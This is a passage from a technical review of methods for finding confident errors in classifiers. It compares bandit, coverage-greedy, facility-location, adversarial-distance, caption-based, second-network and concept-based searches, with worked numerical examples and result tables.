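UUB needs clusters with different error rates. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) tested a related condition on a small image classifier that named the digit and colour of coloured handwritten digits, with 100 possible combinations. The training data left out one digit, one colour or ten random combinations. A language model then chose which combinations to test, using a statistical model of the failures found so far. The search found failures much faster when a whole digit or colour was missing than when the gaps were random. This confirms the need for a pattern in the failures, but it doesn't show how well a search of a fixed pool would work, because the search constructed its test images on request and counted failures at any confidence.

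Photographs rarely come with labels for such properties. In their reimplementation of the bandit, Bansal and Weld formed the clusters with *k*-means, first by confidence and then by raw pixels. This general approach had higher entropy in the original tests, so poor results for their version may be partly due to the clusters rather than the selection rule.

Even good clusters may not help much when labels are scarce. For example, suppose a pool of 1,000 images is split into ten clusters of 100, with 40 errors in one cluster and 60 spread across the other nine. If the search starts by labeling one image from each cluster, it has a 40% chance of finding an error in the first cluster and a 46% chance of finding at least one in the other nine, so the first ten labels are a poor guide to which cluster has the most errors.

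The UCB bonus then makes the search slow to concentrate on the rich cluster. The following rough estimates assume that each cluster produces errors at exactly its average rate, and they ignore the discount. With 50 labels, the rule uses about eight on the rich cluster and finds about six errors in total. Random sampling finds five, and someone who knew the rich cluster from the start would find 20. With 200 labels, or 20% of the pool, the rule uses about 49 on the rich cluster and finds about 30 errors, compared with 20 for random sampling. The budget in the original experiments therefore suited this kind of rule much better than a budget of a few dozen labels would.

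### Adaptive searches in 2026

Some newer selection rules commit to promising options sooner. Two papers from 2026 compare such rules with simpler ones, but neither tests image classifiers.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, searched for failures of an airline customer service agent built on the language model GPT-4o. They had 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios, with 6 to 17 trials per scenario. Each failure scored from 1 to 5 points depending on its consequences, and failures in scenarios that involved irreversible actions scored the most. Their main method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for the failure rate of each scenario. At every step it draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's score, and runs the scenario with the highest result. A scenario with few trials has a wide distribution, so the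 value drawn for it is sometimes high enough to get it another trial. The best version also used features of the scenarios, such as whether they involved a payment, to predict failure rates before the first trial.

The table shows the points each strategy collected, as a percentage of the most that anyone could have collected with hindsight.

| Strategy | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
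|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 24.9 | 26.4 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Epsilon-greedy, failure rate only | 66.5 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
| Epsilon-greedy, failure rate × score | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling, no features | 81.8 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1 | 79.7 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

At 50 trials, Thompson sampling with features had collected about three and a half times as many points as uniform allocation. The gap had narrowed considerably by 700 trials but was still 18.5 percentage points. Most of the early gain doesn't depend on Thompson sampling, since a simple epsilon-greedy rule reached 82.1%. That rule was slightly ahead of Thompson sampling at 100 trials, though not statistically significantly. Thompson sampling was most clearly ahead of it at 300 and 500 trials.

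These figures are probably too optimistic for a search through images. The strategies knew the score of every scenario in advance, but a user rarely knows which images would be the most serious errors. The strategies also earned full points each time the same scenario failed. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more diverse ones.

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. One of its baselines, GP-UCB, adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward, as UCB does, but needs no clusters. It fits a smooth surface, called a Gaussian process, to past results, so each result also changes the estimates for similar inputs. The paper's own method, BasinLens, makes small changes to the worst inputs found so far, such as moving only a simulated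 robot's starting position.

Each search had 64 queries to choose among 12,016 possible settings of a task in which a robot pushes a block. BasinLens found a prediction error above a set threshold in 54.7% of runs, GP-UCB in 40.6% and random search in 10.9%. Both adaptive searches clearly beat random search, but the difference between them could be chance (p = 0.061). The worst error found was significantly larger on average with BasinLens. The ranking changed with the kind of input. GP-UCB was slightly ahead when only one factor varied, and in four tests on Atari games, either random search or a UCB method came first. An adaptive search is therefore not always worth using, and a user may not know in advance whether the pool has a structure that suits it.

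*Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original design, with a bandit that chooses among clusters. Its classifier works on text, and the clusters contain failures that the system has already confirmed, so the bandit decides which kinds of failure to use for retraining. It bases this choice partly on how far a cluster is from those it chose before, information that UUB lacks.

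Adaptive search has also worked on a modern image classifier with generated images instead of a fixed pool. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani et al., 2024) defined 1,032 kinds of dog picture by colour, viewpoint, place, weather and time of day. For each kind tested, it generated images and measured how often a ViT-B/16 network recognised a dog. The search used a model of the results so far to choose the next kind. It found the 10% of kinds with the lowest accuracy after testing well under half of all kinds, while a standard method for covering combinations did little better than random choice. Because the descriptions share properties, a poor result for blue dogs at night also informs the estimate for blue dogs by day, whereas UUB learns about each cluster separately. The search needs no human oracle,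 since every picture is meant to show a dog, but someone has to list the relevant properties beforehand.

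## Greedy search for coverage

In 2018, Bansal and Weld replaced the bandit's fixed reward for each error with a measure of how much of the pool resembles the discovered errors. They built a greedy search to increase this measure.

### Three objections to counting errors

Bansal and Weld illustrate the problem with a drawing of a feature space that contains two "blind spots", regions where the classifier makes high-confidence errors. One search finds seven errors close together in one region, and another finds seven errors spread over both. The utility of Lakkaraju and colleagues gives the two results the same value. Bansal and Weld raise three objections to this:

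- **Near-duplicates.** After five errors from one blind spot, a sixth from the same place is worth as much as the first error from a new one.
- **Extent.** Five photographs of the same white chihuahua are worth as much as five white dogs of different breeds, although only the second set shows how far the blind spot reaches.
- **Frequency.** A freak error that resembles nothing else in the pool is worth as much as one in a crowded region, where the classifier may repeat the mistake on many images.

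The objection about frequency is weaker than the other two. It assumes that the pool resembles the images the classifier will be used on, and that common errors matter more than rare ones, which a medical user might dispute. Frequency can also conflict with novelty, because a new kind of error with few neighbours may be worth less than one more error in a crowded, partly explored region.

### The coverage utility

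Let *S* be the set of errors found so far. The coverage utility is

*U* = sum over all images *x* in the pool of *c*(*x*) × (similarity of *x* to the nearest error in *S*)

where *c*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence on *x*. The utility is zero until the search finds an error. Bansal and Weld took the idea from sensor placement, where each sensor monitors the area around it. Here each error "covers" the images near it, because it gives the user some idea of how the classifier behaves there.

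Similarity is e^(−*d*/σ), where *d* is the distance between two images in feature space and σ sets how far coverage reaches. An image has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.37 to an image at distance σ, and 0.05 to one at distance 3σ. Only the nearest error counts toward an image's coverage, so two errors close together cover little more than one. Errors spread across a blind spot cover more of it, and an error in a crowded region covers more images.

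σ determines how much this utility differs from counting errors. If σ is very small, each error covers only itself, so the utility is the number of errors weighted by confidence. If σ is very large, the first error covers the whole pool, so later ones add almost nothing. The features matter as much as σ, because with the raw pixels that Bansal and Weld used, two white dogs on different backgrounds may be far apart and count as separate discoveries.

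The sum also includes images that the classifier got right. An error surrounded by 100 correct predictions covers all of them. High coverage therefore means that much of the pool looks like some known error, but the search may not have found most of the errors.

In this literature, similar names refer to different formulas. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, defines the standard "facility location" function as the sum, over all items, of the similarity to the nearest chosen item. The coverage utility is therefore a facility location function with confidence weights. Maurer and Bennette later gave the name "facility locations utility" to a different formula.

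### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

A utility is submodular if adding an item to a set never increases the utility by more than adding it to a subset of that set would. The coverage utility is submodular. A correct prediction always adds zero, and an error adds utility only for images that are closer to it than to any earlier error. Finding more errors first can reduce this gain but never increase it.

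Finding the best set of errors is intractable even when all the errors are known. However, for submodular utilities that start at zero and never decrease, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the item with the largest gain produces a set worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best set of the same size. Golovin and Krause (2010) review this classic result in *Adaptive Submodularity* and note that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for all such utilities unless P = NP.

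The guarantee requires the greedy method to know each item's true gain. In a search for errors, the gain depends on a label the oracle hasn't given yet, so only an omniscient search, which already knows where the errors are, can always pick the error with the largest gain. Bansal and Weld say that a real search has no such worst-case bound, because any query may turn out to be a correct prediction and add nothing. They use the omniscient search as a benchmark and call it a "tractable upper bound", but it isn't strictly an upper bound on every search, since the set it finds may be worth less than the best one.

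Golovin and Krause prove a weaker guarantee for items whose value is uncertain. In their example, an engineer places sensors one at a time, and each may fail. The greedy engineer always chooses the location with the largest expected gain, given which sensors have worked so far. If the sensors fail independently and the engineer knows the probabilities, this policy achieves, on average, at least 63% of what the best adaptive policy would. The search is closely analogous, with a query corresponding to placing a sensor and an error to a sensor that works.

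Errors in a pool are not independent, though, and dependence can invalidate the argument. Golovin and Krause give a simple example in which either every item works or none does, with equal probability. An item's expected value is 0.5 at first but rises to 1 once another item works, so returns increase instead of diminishing.

With coverage, too, finding one error can raise the expected gain from the next query. In a cluster of six images, all with confidence 0.9 and pairwise similarity 0.2, a first error would add 1.8 to the utility and a second would add 0.72. If the first discovery raises the estimated chance of another error from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected gain from a query rises from 0.18 to 0.65. A search can learn from its answers only if errors cluster, but this clustering violates the independence that the average-case guarantee requires.

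*Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* proves a more pessimistic result for its own utility, which also has diminishing returns. No efficient search can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible utility in the worst case. The proof constructs pools in which a small hidden set of items encodes the location of a large set of valuable ones, and an efficient search is very unlikely to find the hidden set. Pools of photographs are unlikely to be arranged this way, so a greedy search may still work well in practice.

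### The Greedy-conf algorithm

Bansal and Weld call their main search Greedy-conf because its initial estimates come from the classifier's confidence. It works as follows:

1. Group the pool into clusters with *k*-means, as in their version of the bandit.
2. Give each image an initial chance of being an error. The natural choice for a calibrated classifier is 1 − *c*.
3. For each unlabelled image, calculate how much the utility would rise if the image were an error, and multiply this by its estimated chance of being one.
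4. Send the image with the largest product to the oracle.
5. Update the estimates in that image's cluster and return to step 3.

The update in step 5 is

chance of error = (λ × initial chance + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + labels spent on the cluster)

The constant λ smooths the estimate, as if the search had already labeled λ images from the cluster and found errors at the initial rate. With λ = 2 and an initial chance of 0.1, finding an error on the first label raises the estimate to 0.4, and finding a correct prediction lowers it to 0.067. Without smoothing, the estimate would jump to 1 or 0 after a single label. Each image keeps its own initial chance in the formula, so images in the same cluster can still have different estimates.

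The initial estimates strongly favour less confident images. An image at confidence 0.70 starts with a 30% chance of error and one at 0.99 with 1%, so the second would have to cover 30 times as much to be an equally attractive first query. Early on, Greedy-conf therefore resembles ranking images from least to most confident, with a preference for crowded regions. Bansal and Weld also tried Greedy-uniform, which gives every image the same initial chance of error, but Greedy-conf worked better.

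A simple implementation of step 3 compares every candidate with every image in the pool, which takes about 25 million comparisons per query for a pool of 5,000, the size limit in these experiments. Because of diminishing returns, the gain that an image would bring if it were an error can only fall during the search. An image's old gain is therefore an upper limit on its current gain, and the search can skip any image whose old gain is too low for it to be chosen. Golovin and Krause measured speedups of roughly 4 to 40 times from this "lazy" method on two sensor problems.

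### When the search leaves a productive cluster

Suppose clusters A and B each contain six images, all classified with confidence 0.9. Images in the same cluster have a similarity of 0.8, and images in different clusters have a similarity of 0. The search has found one error in A and none in B.

A second error in A would add only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the utility. It would raise its own coverage from 0.8 to 1, but not that of the other images in A, which already have a similarity of 0.8 to a known error. A first error in B would add 0.9 for itself and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for each of its five neighbours, or 4.5 in total. Suppose the search estimates that 90% of the remaining images in A are errors, but only 10% of those in B.

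| | Another query in A | First query in B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the image is an error | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| Estimated chance of an error | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected gain | 0.162 | 0.45 |

The coverage-greedy search chooses B. A bandit whose estimates have stabilized keeps choosing A, where its estimated number of errors per label is nine times as high as in B.

If B yields only correct predictions, the search eventually returns to A, because B's expected gain falls below A's once B's estimated chance of error is under 3.6%. With λ = 2, this takes four correct predictions in a row. Labeling four images in A instead would have revealed 3.6 errors on average, but would have added only about 0.65 to the utility.

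The printed formula for Greedy-conf is ambiguous about whether to count the chance of error once or twice, because it multiplies that chance by a term the text describes as already being an expected gain. Counting it twice would give values of 0.146 for A and 0.045 for B, and the search would stay in A. Maurer and Bennette count it once when they restate the method, as expected utility requires.

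### Large clusters without errors

In Greedy-conf, only errors provide coverage. If the search has found only correct predictions in a cluster, the cluster remains uncovered, and the possible gain from a first error there does not change. The estimated chance of error does fall, but in a large cluster it may have to fall a long way before the search moves elsewhere.

For example, suppose one cluster has 500 images and another has 50, with the same confidence and similarity as before, an initial chance of 0.1 and λ = 2. A first error would add about 360 in the large cluster and 36 in the small one. If the large cluster contains no errors, the search labels 18 of its images, more than a third of a budget of 50, before it tries the small one. Some extra effort on the large cluster is reasonable, since a blind spot there would affect more images, but the search would poorly serve a user who wanted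 to sample both clusters.

Active learning has a similar utility that avoids this behaviour. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) also sums a weight times a similarity over the pool, but it measures similarity to the nearest labelled image, whatever its label. One label in the large cluster would then cover most of it. The gain from a query no longer depends on the oracle's answer, so the search can calculate it beforehand, and the 63% guarantee holds for the pool. The weighting is also reversed, with more weight on images the model is uncertain about, because the aim is to train a better model.

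They also update two of Bansal and Weld's choices. Their similarities come from networks that learned visual features without labels, which should group photographs by content better than raw pixels do. They set σ to the smallest distance between any two labelled images, so each image covers a smaller area as labels accumulate. On ImageNet with few labels, their method raised accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points over random selection. Coverage without the uncertainty weights gained 10.6 points, and a standard uncertainty ranking gained 1.8. Coverage helps choose training images when labels are scarce, but these experiments did not look for confident errors. *CÆNL* (2026), an active-learning paper, uses the same formula in a method it compares with its own.

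*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo et al., 2026) combines coverage with an estimate of failure to test robots and self-driving software. Its starting formula adds the two instead of multiplying them, so a very unfamiliar test could be chosen even if it is unlikely to fail. To prevent this, the final algorithm shortlists the scenarios least like those already tested, keeps the ones with a predicted severity above a threshold, and picks one from each of several clusters. The predictions draw on a substitute that takes fewer resources to run than the real system, such as a simulator. Across the paper's tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and active-learning methods. Because both the substitute and the selection rule differ from those of Greedy-conf, the result doesn't show how much the coverage step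 contributed.

### Errors near confident images

Maurer and Bennette point out, and Bennette and colleagues repeat, that the coverage utility can reward the wrong errors. It weights each covered image by the classifier's confidence in that image's prediction, so an error near many confident predictions scores well even if the classifier was unsure about the error itself.

Suppose the classifier gets an image wrong at confidence 0.66, and 20 images at confidence 0.95 each have a similarity of 0.5 to it. If the search finds this error first, the utility increases by 0.66 + 20 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 10.2. An error at confidence 0.99 with only two such neighbours would add 1.9. Raising the first error's confidence to 0.99 would increase its utility by only 3%. The less confident error is also much easier to find, so a search can gain coverage from errors that the user should have expected. Maurer and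 Bennette report that lowest-confidence-first ranking achieved more coverage utility than the coverage-greedy search, contrary to what Bansal and Weld found.

Bansal and Weld intended the weights to steer the search towards regions of high confidence. This would work if nearby images had similar confidence, but Maurer and Bennette note that nothing guarantees this. The weights are also too similar to steer the search much. With a threshold of 0.65, the largest possible weight is only 1.54 times the smallest, while the number of neighbours can differ by a factor of hundreds.

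The criticism of the formula is correct, but a user may still care about the error at 0.66. The error is a useful lead if its 20 confident neighbours share whatever misled the classifier, because some of them may be wrong too, but not if they share only a background colour.

### The facility-location utility

Maurer and Bennette propose a utility that rewards the confidence of the errors themselves:

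*W* = (sum over discovered errors of log(1/(1 − *c*))) − (average distance from each image in the pool to the nearest discovered error)

The name comes from a planning problem in which a company chooses sites for warehouses. Each site brings some benefit, and the company also wants every customer to be close to a warehouse. Here the discovered errors are the warehouses and the pool images are the customers. (The spread measure uses the same average distance, but to the nearest queried image.)

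The reward is based on how hard an error should be to find. If a calibrated classifier has confidence *c*, a person needs to label 1/(1 − *c*) images at that confidence, on average, to find one error. The reward is the natural logarithm of that number. Maurer and Bennette explain in the preprint that they took the logarithm to keep the search from using a limited budget to look for extremely rare errors.

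| Confidence | Average labels per error, if calibrated | Reward for an error | Expected reward per label, if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.05 |

An error at 0.99 earns 3.8 times as much as one at 0.70. Without the logarithm, it would earn 30 times as much.

The last column shows that, because of the logarithm, less confident images have a higher expected reward even when the classifier is calibrated, so the reward alone would send the search to them first. To match a calibrated image at 0.70, an image at 0.99 must have a nearly 8% chance of error instead of 1%. The most overconfident images therefore don't always have the highest expected rewards, although the preprint says they do. An image at 0.99 with a 5% chance of error is five times as likely to be wrong as its confidence implies, yet its expected reward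 is 0.23, less than the calibrated image's 0.36. Without the logarithm, the expected reward would be 1 for every calibrated image and higher only where the classifier was overconfident, which is the comparison the SDR makes.

The reward for an error also doesn't shrink when the search has already found similar ones. The tenth near-duplicate at confidence 0.99 still has a reward of 4.61, so the first objection to the bandit's utility partly applies here too. Only the distance term favours variety, and its influence depends on the scale of the features.

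In the two-cluster example, the scale of the features can change where the search goes next. Suppose that images in the same cluster are 1 apart and images in different clusters are 10 apart. A second error in A would add 2.39 to *W*, and a first error in B would add 6.89. The chances of finding these errors are 0.9 and 0.1, so the expected gains are 2.15 and 0.69, and the search stays in A. If someone multiplies all the features by ten without changing the images or the classifier, the expected gains become 2.82 and 4.81, and the search goes to B. Maurer and Bennette suggest rescaling the two terms to suit the application, but a user with no labels has little basis for choosing the scale.

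### Predicting errors with a regression

Like Greedy-conf, the facility-location search is greedy and labels the image with the highest expected utility at each step. This utility depends on the chance of an error and the gain an error would bring. Maurer and Bennette estimate the chance of an error with a logistic regression instead of clusters. They fit it to the labelled images, with confidence and the image features as inputs, and refit it after each new label to update the estimate for every remaining image. Until the labelled images include at least one error and one correct prediction, the search uses 1 − *c* as the estimate.

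A regression can generalise further than separate clusters. If the first few errors all have light backgrounds and one feature measures brightness, the regression estimates a higher chance of error for light images throughout the pool. Greedy-conf would have to learn the pattern again in each cluster.

Logistic regression assumes that the chance of error rises or falls steadily along any direction in the feature space, so it can't assign a high chance of error to two blind spots and a low one to a region of correct predictions between them. Clusters can represent this case, which is where diversity matters most. The regression is also unreliable at the start. With two labelled images and several features, many regressions separate the error from the correct prediction perfectly, but they can give different predictions for the rest of the pool. Maurer and Bennette acknowledge that the search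 learns slowly when the budget is small. They chose logistic regression as a familiar example, and the method could use any model that predicts a probability of error.

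## Searches guided by signals other than confidence

A second signal improves a search only if it provides information that the confidence score doesn't. Shin and Kim found that ordinary feature distances add little, so other searches use signals less closely related to the confidence score, such as how the classifier responds to small changes in an image or how people describe the image.

### Images that change label too easily

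Bennette and colleagues based their 2020 search on adversarial distance. It measures whether a prediction flips more easily than other predictions of the same confidence. The search works as follows:

1. Alter each image in the pool until the classifier predicts a different label, keeping the change as small as possible.
2. Measure the average difference per pixel between the original and the altered image.
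3. Plot these differences against the classifier's confidence in the original images and fit a smooth curve, which gives the expected change at each confidence.
4. Subtract the expected change from the measured one. The result is the adversarial distance.
5. Send the images to the oracle in order, starting with the lowest distance.

The first four steps need no true labels. The label after the change can be right or wrong, and nobody checks whether the altered image still looks the same to a person.

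Without subtracting the expected change, the search would largely rank images from lowest to highest confidence, because less confident predictions tend to flip more easily. Suppose the expected change is 1 unit at a confidence of 0.70 and 4 units at 0.95. An image at 0.95 that flips after 2 units has a distance of 2 − 4 = −2. An image at 0.70 that flips after 0.25 units has a distance of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so it comes later in the order even though it took a much smaller change. In the experiments, the images the search chose had about the same range of confidence as a random sample.

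The order of the images also depends on the scale. The formula uses the plain difference between the expected and actual change, but Bennette and colleagues fitted their example curve to the logarithm of the change, where differences correspond to ratios. The first image flipped after half the expected change and the second after a quarter, so the second would come first on a logarithmic scale. The plain scale favours confident images because an image can't fall below the curve by more than the curve's height, which is greater for confident images.

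### What a fragile prediction may rest on

Bennette and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that classifiers use some features that predict the label well but have little to do with the task as people understand it. Small changes to an image destroy these features more easily than the features people use. They cite a classifier that confidently mistook street lights for traffic lights when the sky behind them was blue. Other researchers had discovered this bias by looking at the images that needed the least change to alter the classifier's prediction.

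In one example from Bennette and colleagues, the classifier called a shoe "not shoe", apparently because of its toe and missing heel. After a small change to the image, the classifier called it a shoe, and the back of the shoe now seemed to matter most. They conclude that the original image contained good evidence for the right label, so the classifier should have been less confident. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with only three images, and the tool they used only estimates which parts of an image influenced a prediction.

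Other research gives the idea mixed support. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that classifiers tend to be overconfident on images whose predicted class can be changed by a small adversarial perturbation. The general trend held on ImageNet, but classifiers were relatively well calibrated on the least robust images. The study grouped images by robustness without adjusting for confidence, so it doesn't directly test adversarial distance as a search signal.

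*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* measured how stable predictions were under small, harmless changes to an image. In every family of models, stability was on average worse than confidence at detecting errors on unaltered images. The paper predicts that stability will add information when the output for the original image is misleading, as with a confident error.

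### Why the yield falls

On the cat-and-dog pool, adversarial distance search had an average SDR of about 4 after 20 labels but only a little over 2 after 50. Because the SDR is cumulative, it must have been much lower for the last 30 labels alone than for all 50. If the SDR after 50 labels was 2.2 and the average confidence of the queried images stayed the same, the last 30 labels revealed no more errors than the confidence scores predicted.

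The search by adversarial distance labels the most unusual images first, and the remaining images behave more and more like others of the same confidence. It also doesn't learn from the oracle's answers. If the first five errors are all light-furred dogs, other light-furred dogs don't move up the list. Bennette and colleagues suggest using adversarial distance for the first few labels, then giving the errors found to a search that can learn from them.

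The method works on a black-box classifier, as long as the classifier accepts altered images. It needs a lot of computation before the first image is labeled, because finding a small change takes many predictions per image. If it took 1,000, a pool of 2,000 images would require two million predictions, which could be expensive on a paid web service.

The signal can be misleading. The method finds changes by trial and error, so an image can look stable only because the method missed a smaller change. A confident error can also be truly stable, for example if a dog looks like a cat in every respect that the classifier uses. Conversely, an easily flipped prediction may still be correct.

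### Adversarial distance for other data

Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, extended the search to any data with numerical features. They trained a stand-in network to imitate the classifier's confidence scores on 50,000 artificial items that covered the range of every feature. They then used the stand-in to work out how to change each item. The remaining steps are the same. They assumed that the user can request as many predictions from the classifier as needed.

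The tests used three small datasets with deliberately biased training data. Each search used 50 labels on a pool of 250 items, and the results are averages over 100 pools. In the table, a fit of 1 would mean the stand-in imitated the classifier perfectly.

| Data | Classifier's test accuracy | Fit of the stand-in (R²) | SDR of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, subjective or objective | 81% | 0.86 | Near 1 |
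| Speech sounds, nasal or oral | 81% | 0.99 | Quickly near 2, then steady |
| Yeast data, two classes | 74% | 0.99 | Well above 1, but falling |

Bennette and colleagues take the first result as a sign that the sentence classifier is well behaved, since it showed little or no overconfidence on the critical class. They may be right, but the stand-in was least accurate on this dataset, so the search may have missed a small group of overconfident predictions. On the yeast data, the classifier was so overconfident that even random sampling had an SDR above 1, so fragility explains only part of the high ratio.

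None of these datasets had more than ten features. Bennette and colleagues expect the stand-in to work less well as the number of features grows, and recommend using a method designed for the type of data in that case. They did not test classifiers hardened against small changes, for which fragility might be a weaker signal.

### Comparing image features with human descriptions

Adversarial distance depends entirely on the classifier's behavior. *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021) adds human descriptions as a second source of information. In its example, a classifier trained on zebras, birds and trains classified an airplane as a bird with a confidence of 0.999. The images most similar to the airplane in the model's features might be birds in the sky, whereas human descriptions would group it with other airplanes.

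The model features came from ResNet-50, a network pretrained on photographs. The human features came from five captions per image, each written by a different person. Software extracted the nouns, merged synonyms, and gave more weight to nouns that appeared in the captions of few other images.

For every image with a confidence of at least 0.65, Han and colleagues ranked the other images by similarity, once with each set of features. They compared the top 100 images on the two lists using rank-biased overlap, which is 0 when the lists have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. This measure weights the top ranks most heavily. The search flags the images with the lowest overlap.

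In their experiment, the test images came from six classes, but the initial training data contained no airplanes, giraffes or clocks. In each iteration, they added flagged images to the training data and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 by the fifth iteration when they added only images of the missing classes, but took until the tenth to reach 0.82 when they added flagged images of any class.

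Accuracy started so low because the classifier had no label for about half of the test images. Much of the improvement probably came from giving it examples of the missing classes, regardless of how the search found them. The faster version also requires someone to know which classes are missing.

Retraining also lowered the classifier's confidence in its wrong predictions for the missing classes. The average started at 0.785 and fell significantly over the next two iterations, so an ordinary check of uncertain predictions would catch more of the remaining errors.

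It is less clear how much the flagging contributed. Of the first 100 images that Han and colleagues flagged, 55 belonged to missing classes, but so did 51% of all test images in that iteration. Random selection would have done almost as well, unless missing classes were much rarer among the images above the confidence threshold. The result may be weak because the comparison ignores the predicted label. If the model features group airplanes with other airplanes, the two lists agree, even if the classifier labels them all as birds. The search also flags some correctly classified images because they contain several objects, which may carry different weight in the model and the captions.

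The biggest drawback is the amount of captioning required. A pool of 1,000 images needs 5,000 captions before the search can flag anything, and captions usually name the main object. Han and colleagues even labeled each flagged image with the most frequent noun in its captions. Anyone with such captions could find most of the errors by comparing the nouns with the classifier's predictions. The method might be more useful if the descriptions didn't reveal the label, as when someone describes a skin lesion without diagnosing it. The method also needs access to the classifier's features and, for the retraining, to the classifier itself.

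### Disagreement with a second network

*A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Dong, Zhang and Demartini, 2020) compares the classifier's predictions with clusters built from a second network's features, so it needs no captions. The method computes features for the pool with ResNet-50 and sorts the images into as many clusters as there are classes, so a cat-and-dog pool has two. It then matches each cluster to a class. The images whose cluster label differs from the classifier's prediction form the first "candidate region".

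The oracle labels the images in this region, starting with those that lie most evenly between the clusters. The search then trains the second network on these labels and uses it to predict labels for the rest of the pool. Any images with new disagreements between the second network and the classifier form the next region. The search stops when it has used up the budget or the two networks agree on all the remaining images.

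This search needs only the classifier's predicted labels and confidence scores. Before the oracle's first label, it requires little more than running the pool through a free network and clustering the results. Unlike adversarial distance search, it learns from the oracle's answers.

The second network has to be right where the classifier is wrong. If both networks call a white dog a cat, the image never enters a candidate region. Dong and colleagues tested the search on Kaggle13 with a small five-layer classifier that had seen no black cats in training. The second network, ResNet-50, had a clear advantage because it had been trained on ImageNet, which contains many breeds of dog and several kinds of cat. A user with such a good second network might prefer to use it instead of the classifier.

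At a confidence threshold of 0.65, the search had an identification accuracy of 81%, which appears to be the share of queried images that were errors. At 0.95, it was 40%. A calibrated classifier would be wrong on fewer than 5% of its predictions above 0.95, so either the search was very effective at that threshold or the classifier was badly overconfident.

Dong and colleagues also simulated oracles that make mistakes. With 30% of the answers wrong, the search still found about 320 errors, while the coverage-greedy search found fewer than 200. When several unreliable people labelled each image, the budget covered only a third as many images, and the search performed poorly for the first 100 queries because the second network had too few correct examples to learn from. A user who can get only a few dozen labels may have the same problem.

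### Asking people to break a rule

*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) lets people create errors as well as find them. The method first learns short rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions. For film reviews, a rule might be that a review is positive if it contains "best" and doesn't contain "bad".

A worker then sees a review from the pool that fits the rule. If it is actually negative, the worker has found an error. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule, for example "The best part was the end credits." The rewritten review counts as an error if the classifier labels it positive with high confidence. A worker who can't find a suitable rewrite can reject the task.

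A bandit algorithm estimates, for every rule, how often the original items are errors, how often the rewritten ones fool the classifier, and how often workers give up. It uses these estimates to choose a rule for each task by Thompson sampling.

In experiments on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, the method's total utility was 32% to 69% higher than that of the bandit search by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Most of this gain doesn't seem to come from the new bandit, because choosing rules at random worked about as well. Showing workers the rules helped greatly on every dataset except the film reviews, where the rules had a precision of only 60.7%, so they often described the classifier's behaviour incorrectly.

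Workers could also create errors that were not in the pool, which gave the method an advantage over searching only existing items. A rewritten review can reveal a weakness in the classifier, but it doesn't show how often real reviews trigger it.

The method works with a black-box classifier that accepts new items, and learning the rules takes few resources. But each task can take more work than a simple label, because the worker may have to rewrite the item. Vandenhof and Law tested only text. Images would be harder because the rules would need features that people can recognise, and workers would have to alter photographs. Han and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask workers to produce misclassified images by hand, although image generators might now make this easier.

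### Concepts from a vision-language model

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, combine several signals to estimate how likely each image is to be an error. Their new signal uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same feature space, so that a picture of a snowy street lies close to the word "snow". The method finds the ten concepts closest to each image and calculates a concept failure ratio for each:

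concept failure ratio = (misclassified training images with the concept) / (all training images with the concept)

If 200 training images contain snow and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong, the ratio for "snow" is 0.15. The method learns a linear conversion from the classifier's features to CLIP's to avoid running CLIP on every new image.

A logistic regression estimates the chance of an error from three groups of inputs:

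- **The classifier's output:** the predicted class, the class probabilities, the logits and the DeepGini score.
- **Similar training images:** the share of the nearest ones whose true label matches the predicted class, with closer images counting more.
- **Concepts:** the failure ratios of the image's ten concepts.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues trained the regression on the classifier's own training images, where they could check which predictions were wrong. They then used it to rank the test images by their estimated chance of being misclassified. The concept ratios and the similarity score had the most influence on the result.

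Each ranking's score is its fault detection rate, which is the number of different faults found divided by the number of labels or the total number of faults, whichever is smaller. A "fault" is a cluster of similar misclassified images. The table compares CAFD with the best of five other methods at each budget.

| Share of test images labelled | CIFAR-10: CAFD / best rival | CIFAR-100: CAFD / best rival | ImageNet: CAFD / best rival |
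|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| 3% | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.63 |
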